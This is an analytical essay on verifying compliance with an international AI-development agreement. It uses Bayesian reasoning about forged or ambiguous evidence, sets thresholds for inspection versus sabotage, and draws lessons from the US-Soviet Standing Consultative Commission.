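Power-company records and archived satellite pictures can reduce an arbiter's doubts about State A's thermal image but will rarely remove them, so the arbiter has to act on a probability. The probability required depends on the response, since a suspicion strong enough to justify sending inspectors to State B's warehouse may be far too weak to justify attacking it.

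### Turning evidence into a probability

Before State A makes its accusation, the arbiter has some idea of how likely a breach is. Probability theory gives a rule for revising that estimate. It works with odds, meaning the chance of a breach divided by the chance of compliance:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a breach than if there was none.

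The figures in this example, which concerns State A's chip log, are invented. Before seeing the log, the arbiter puts the chance of a breach at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If State B carried out the run, there is an 80% chance that State A would produce a log like this one. If State B complied, there is a 1% chance that an honest error would produce such a log and a 9% chance that someone would fabricate one, or 10% in all. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80 ÷ 10, or 8, and the odds rise to 8 to 19. The probability of a breach is now about 30%, six times what it was, but State B is still more likely to have complied than not.

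A more convincing log would hardly change this. If experts could rule out honest error, the probability would rise only to 32%, because a skilled forger can make a log that looks as good as a real one. Even if every breach left such evidence behind, an innocent State B would still have a 9% chance of facing a fabricated log, so the ratio couldn't exceed 100 ÷ 9, or about 11, and the probability couldn't exceed 37%.

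| Evidence | Chance of it if State B complied | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The log alone | 10% | 8 | 30% |
| The log and a copy supplied by State A's ally | 10% | 8 | 30% |
| The log and a thermal image, if a forger would fake both together | 9% | 7 | 27% |
| The log and an independent source of equal strength | 1% | 64 | 77% |
| An authenticated log, with the chance of fabrication cut to 0.1% | 1.1% | 73 | 79% |

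The copy adds nothing, because the ally would have it whether or not the log was true. If anyone who forged the log would have forged the thermal image too, the image slightly lowers the probability of a breach, because a real breach would produce both exhibits only 64% of the time.

One authenticated log is slightly stronger evidence than two independent unauthenticated sources. But authentication doesn't stop State A from planting evidence. If there is also a 1% chance that State A's front company started a real run on State B's chips, the authenticated log gives only a 67% probability of a breach.

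A government's conclusion depends as much on its starting estimate as on the evidence. The same unauthenticated log would raise a 1% suspicion to 7% and a 20% suspicion to 67%, so two governments that agree about the log could still disagree about whether State B is in breach. Governments start from different estimates. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, observed that US verification requirements would ordinarily be far more relaxed in an agreement with the United Kingdom than in one with North Korea. Treating countries differently is sensible, but it lets a government reach the verdict it wants by choosing its starting estimate after seeing the evidence. An arbiter could guard against this by recording its estimate for each party when the agreement begins.

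### The threshold for acting

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed breach. When the probability of a breach is *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average and holding back costs *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which gives a simple rule:

*act if p is greater than F ÷ (F + M)*

Inspecting an innocent State B causes some disruption and may expose a few secrets, while failing to inspect a guilty one could let it finish the model. If the first harm (*F*) is 1 and the second (*M*) is 9, the threshold is 10%. For sabotage, *F* is very large because a mistaken attack could start a war. *M* is smaller because State A could still turn to inspectors or sanctions instead. The figures might then be reversed, with *F* at 9 and *M* at 1, which makes the threshold 90%.

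State A's log puts the probability of breach at 30%, which is high enough to justify an inspection but far too low to justify sabotage. Starting from a probability of 5%, an inspection requires a likelihood ratio of only about 2, whereas sabotage requires 171. No single source in this example could reach 171, because even if forgery were impossible, the 1% rate of honest error would limit the ratio to 80. Two independent sources would give a combined ratio of 64, and a third would raise the ratio to 512 and the probability of breach to 96%.

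These thresholds are based on everyone's losses, but State A may consider only its own. If it does, and State B would bear eight of the nine units of harm from a mistaken attack, State A's threshold for sabotage falls to 50%. Two independent sources would then be enough.

Fear can lower the threshold much further. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it powerless might rate the harm from a missed breach at 81 instead of 1, which would lower its threshold for sabotage to 10%, the same as for an inspection. This is a serious problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each rival acts on its own estimate of the danger.

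### How penalties invite fabrication

The 9% chance that a chip log is fabricated depends on what a forger stands to gain. Suppose State A loses 5 units by faking a good log, including the risk of exposure, and the arbiter believes the fake half the time. If belief leads only to an inspection, worth 2 units to State A, the average gain is 1, which is less than the loss. If it leads to sanctions worth 20, the average gain is 10, which is more than the loss.

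An arbiter should therefore expect more fabrication when more depends on the evidence. The table varies the chance of fabrication and keeps the other figures from State A's case.

| What the log leads to directly | Chance of fabrication | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An inspection | 2% | 27 | 58% |
| Sanctions | 9% | 8 | 30% |
| Sabotage, or the end of the agreement | 20% | 4 | 17% |

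So the same log is least convincing as evidence for severe responses, which require the most proof. Harsh penalties also make an accusation less credible by deterring real breaches. If fear of sanctions cut the starting chance of a breach from 5% to 2%, State A's log would raise it only to 14%.

The risk of forged evidence strengthens the case for an inspectorate, under which an accusation can trigger an inspection but not a penalty. A state that forged a log to accuse a rival would then gain very little unless it could also fool the inspectors, and planting a roomful of chips on the rival's territory is a much larger operation than forging a log.

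### Responses short of punishment

In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list five responses, in order of increasing severity:

1. The monitor asks the host for clarification.
2. It investigates the suspected sites, organisations or employees more closely, for instance by sampling more of their records or assigning more analysts and satellites.
3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
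4. It demands that the host switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose the penalty with some probability.

A closer investigation is expensive for everyone, so an honest host has a reason to keep its records in order. The International Atomic Energy Agency conducts a similar investigation when it responds to an ambiguous finding by remeasuring a facility's whole stock of nuclear material.

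Verification can also become more intrusive in small steps. A test that reports only "pass" or "fail" reveals a single bit, while the weights of a large model may fill terabytes. A few kilobytes of extra detail could settle some disputes, though Baker and colleagues warn that even this much might leak an algorithm or some training data. More people could also examine the host's declarations, starting with its own employees. As a last resort, the monitor would read the host's code.

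During a pause, the monitor can be sure that no breach is continuing on the clusters the host has declared, but a breach on a secret cluster could continue. A pause also rewards a false accusation, because State A's companies gain an advantage for every week that State B's chips stand idle. An agreement could reduce that reward by making State A switch off an equal amount of computing power, or pay compensation if the inspectors find nothing.

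Partial penalties are meant for a host that divides a serious breach into many ambiguous ones. If ten unrelated incidents each had a 30% chance of being a breach, the chance that all ten were innocent would be less than 3%. This calculation holds only if the incidents are unrelated, and a rival that fabricated one accusation could fabricate ten. A small penalty for each accusation would give it a reason to. I would be wary of any partial penalty based on a series of complaints from one accuser.

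### What consultation settled between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle requests for clarification about their first agreements limiting missiles and missile defences. Delegations from both countries met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of what became of each complaint. The table gives four examples.

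| Concern | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| In 1973 the United States saw new Soviet silos that might hold extra missiles | The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres. Further intelligence supported this, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977 |
| In 1973 and 1974 a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, perhaps to develop a banned defence | The Soviet Union denied testing it for that purpose. The tracking stopped soon afterwards |
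| In early 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling old missile launchers | It admitted that 41 were overdue and finished them by June. Until then, it began no sea trials of submarines carrying the replacements |
| The Soviet Union complained that large shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view | The United States said they were protection from the weather, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |

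American analysts made an honest error about the silos: they saw real construction but suspected the wrong purpose. Nobody established what the radar was for, but the activity that worried the United States ended. The American shelters came down without anyone having to admit a breach.

Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguous situations before outsiders concluded there had been a violation. He said the United States had raised the radar question without revealing its intelligence sources. Graybeal was defending a body he had helped to run, and the Carter administration was then asking the Senate to approve another arms treaty. Both had reasons to present the record favourably, so the specific outcomes are more persuasive than the general praise.

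Consulting in private first also helps against fabricated evidence. If State A forges a log of State B's activity, an innocent State B will know the log is false, so State A gains nothing by showing it to State B alone. State A needs to persuade others who don't know the truth, and a requirement to consult State B before approaching them would give State B time to prepare a rebuttal.

The commission did much worse with a deliberate breach. The Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States objected for years, in the commission and elsewhere. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit until October 1989 that the radar violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

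Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, dismissed the commission as a technical forum for ambiguities when "the problem is violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. But Duffy and Loukiantzev judged that it had resolved disputes productively except when political relations were most hostile. Rivals with an AI agreement would most need such a commission when their relations were that hostile.

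Some later consultations clearly succeeded. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), an international expert report for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes how the two governments dealt with American overestimates of the power of Soviet nuclear tests. In 1988 each side set off a test explosion while instruments at the site measured its power, which gave analysts a reliable basis for reading the seismic data. In August 1997 a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site raised fears of a secret explosion. American and Russian officials consulted, obtained more data and concluded that it was an earthquake. The commission for the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals also issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements, many about practical details of inspections.

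### Graded findings

A verdict of "breach" or "no breach" doesn't show how sure the arbiter is. The United States grades its findings about other countries' compliance by certainty. The Foreign Service Journal explains that officials list the relevant obligations, describe the suspicious activity and compare the two. If the data or the obligations are unclear, they may call the result a "likely violation" or a "highly probable violation". In 2009 no other country produced such formal assessments, and the United States did so because Congress required it.

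Grades of this kind are useful, but a finding should grade the facts and the interpretation of the agreement separately, because a single grade doesn't show which is in doubt. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground used "debris" in its English text and "osadki" in its Russian one, and the two words differ slightly in meaning. GCSP reports that the two sides disputed whether underground tests that released only radioactive gas across a border were breaches. They could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about what the treaty prohibited. In an AI case, State A and State B might accept the same logs but dispute whether two companies' linked computations counted as one run.

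For the facts, an agreement could attach each grade to a probability and a response. This is one possible scheme:

| Finding | Probability of a breach | Strongest response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared | Below 2% | Close the case |
| Unresolved | 2% to 10% | Ask for clarification |
| Suspicious | 10% to 50% | Inspect |
| Likely breach | 50% to 90% | Pause the suspected site temporarily |
| Highly probable breach | Above 90% | Impose lasting penalties |

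State A's log would put State B in the "suspicious" range. Suppose inspectors then found a working commercial service in the warehouse, along with records that were 25 times more probable if State B had complied than if it had not. The probability of a breach would fall from 30% to below 2%, and State B would be entitled to a public statement that the case was closed. An accusation that nobody can withdraw or dismiss keeps its political value however weak the evidence for it becomes. GCSP's experts ask whether existing treaties allow a verdict of innocence and, if they don't, how an issue can leave the agenda.

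Nobody can measure the chance that a rival will forge a chip log, so the precise percentages would give a false impression of accuracy. They are useful mainly because the arbiter has to state its assumptions to produce them. If two council members disagree, they can find out whether they differ about forgery, honest error or the starting estimate, and look for evidence on that point.

### The right to answer

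GCSP's experts found no arms control treaty that lets a party take a dispute to an independent court and oblige the accused to answer and accept the judgment. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties mention the International Court of Justice, but only for advisory opinions. In practice, an accused state makes its case to other governments.

Letting State B see the evidence is fair, and it also helps the arbiter. Suppose State B sees the log and the dates and place it covers. If innocent, it has a 60% chance of producing records that contradict the log, and if guilty, it has a 10% chance of faking such records well enough to pass. A successful rebuttal lowers the probability of a breach from 30% to 7%, which is below the threshold for an inspection, while a failed one raises it to 49%.

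Now suppose that State A shows the log only to the arbiter. State B doesn't know which week or building to address, so even if it is innocent, it has only a 15% chance of producing the right records. Because of this secrecy, State B's failure to produce them is almost worthless as evidence of guilt, raising the probability from 30% to just 31%.

Even if State A has to protect the engineer, it could often tell State B the place, dates and alleged size of the run without revealing the source. If those details would expose her, the evidence could still guide inspectors, as Ifft suggested. But no lasting penalty should rest on evidence the accused state has had no chance to contest, because nobody can know how an innocent state would have answered it.

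### When waiting helps the violator

One objection to all these steps is that a guilty State B would use the time they take to finish its model. Daley writes that detecting a run after the host has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The Soviet Union could dismantle its late launchers and its Siberian radar, but State B can't prove that it has deleted every copy of its model. One of The Foreign Service Journal's tests for an effective agreement is whether states have remedies that can reverse the damage in time, and an AI agreement may fail that test once the model has been copied.

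The threshold rule can take this into account. Suppose that an inspection would settle the question, but that there is a chance *q* that State B would finish and copy its model first. Waiting then costs *p* × *q* × *M* on average, and the threshold for acting without waiting becomes:

*F ÷ (F + q × M)*

If a false alarm and a missed breach would be equally harmful, the ordinary threshold for imposing sanctions is 50%. If waiting has a 10% chance of being too late, State A should impose them immediately only if it is at least 91% sure of a breach. If that chance is 50%, the threshold falls to 67%, and the 77% from two independent sources would be enough. If State A has only the log, which makes it 30% sure, it should wait however great the risk of delay. The objection is therefore strongest when the evidence is already good and the run is nearly complete.

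A timetable can keep *q* low. Suppose State A notices a seven-week run two weeks after it starts, which leaves 35 days. If clarification takes three days, an inspection five and repeating part of the computation seven, the process takes 15 days. If State B made each stage take three times as long, the process would take 45 days and end after the run had finished. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for each stage and let the next stage begin automatically if the host misses the deadline. The US-Soviet commission's usual schedule would have been far too slow for this, though either commissioner could call extra sessions.

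Daley proposes that chips report on a run while it is in progress, along with a rapid procedure for challenges and a graduated set of consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of reciprocal market access. These measures would help with declared clusters. At a secret site, inspectors would have to arrive early, which the 10% threshold allows.

Early action can also be reversible. While inspectors investigate, State B could be required to halt any training and keep the suspected model inside the building, with monitors watching the network connection and the exits. The Soviet Union accepted a similar restriction in 1976, when it held back its new submarines until it had dismantled the old launchers. If the warehouse really does house a commercial service, State B would lose some customers during a week's interruption, and State A could be required to compensate it. The halt would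 also keep a forbidden training run from finishing before the inspectors reached it.
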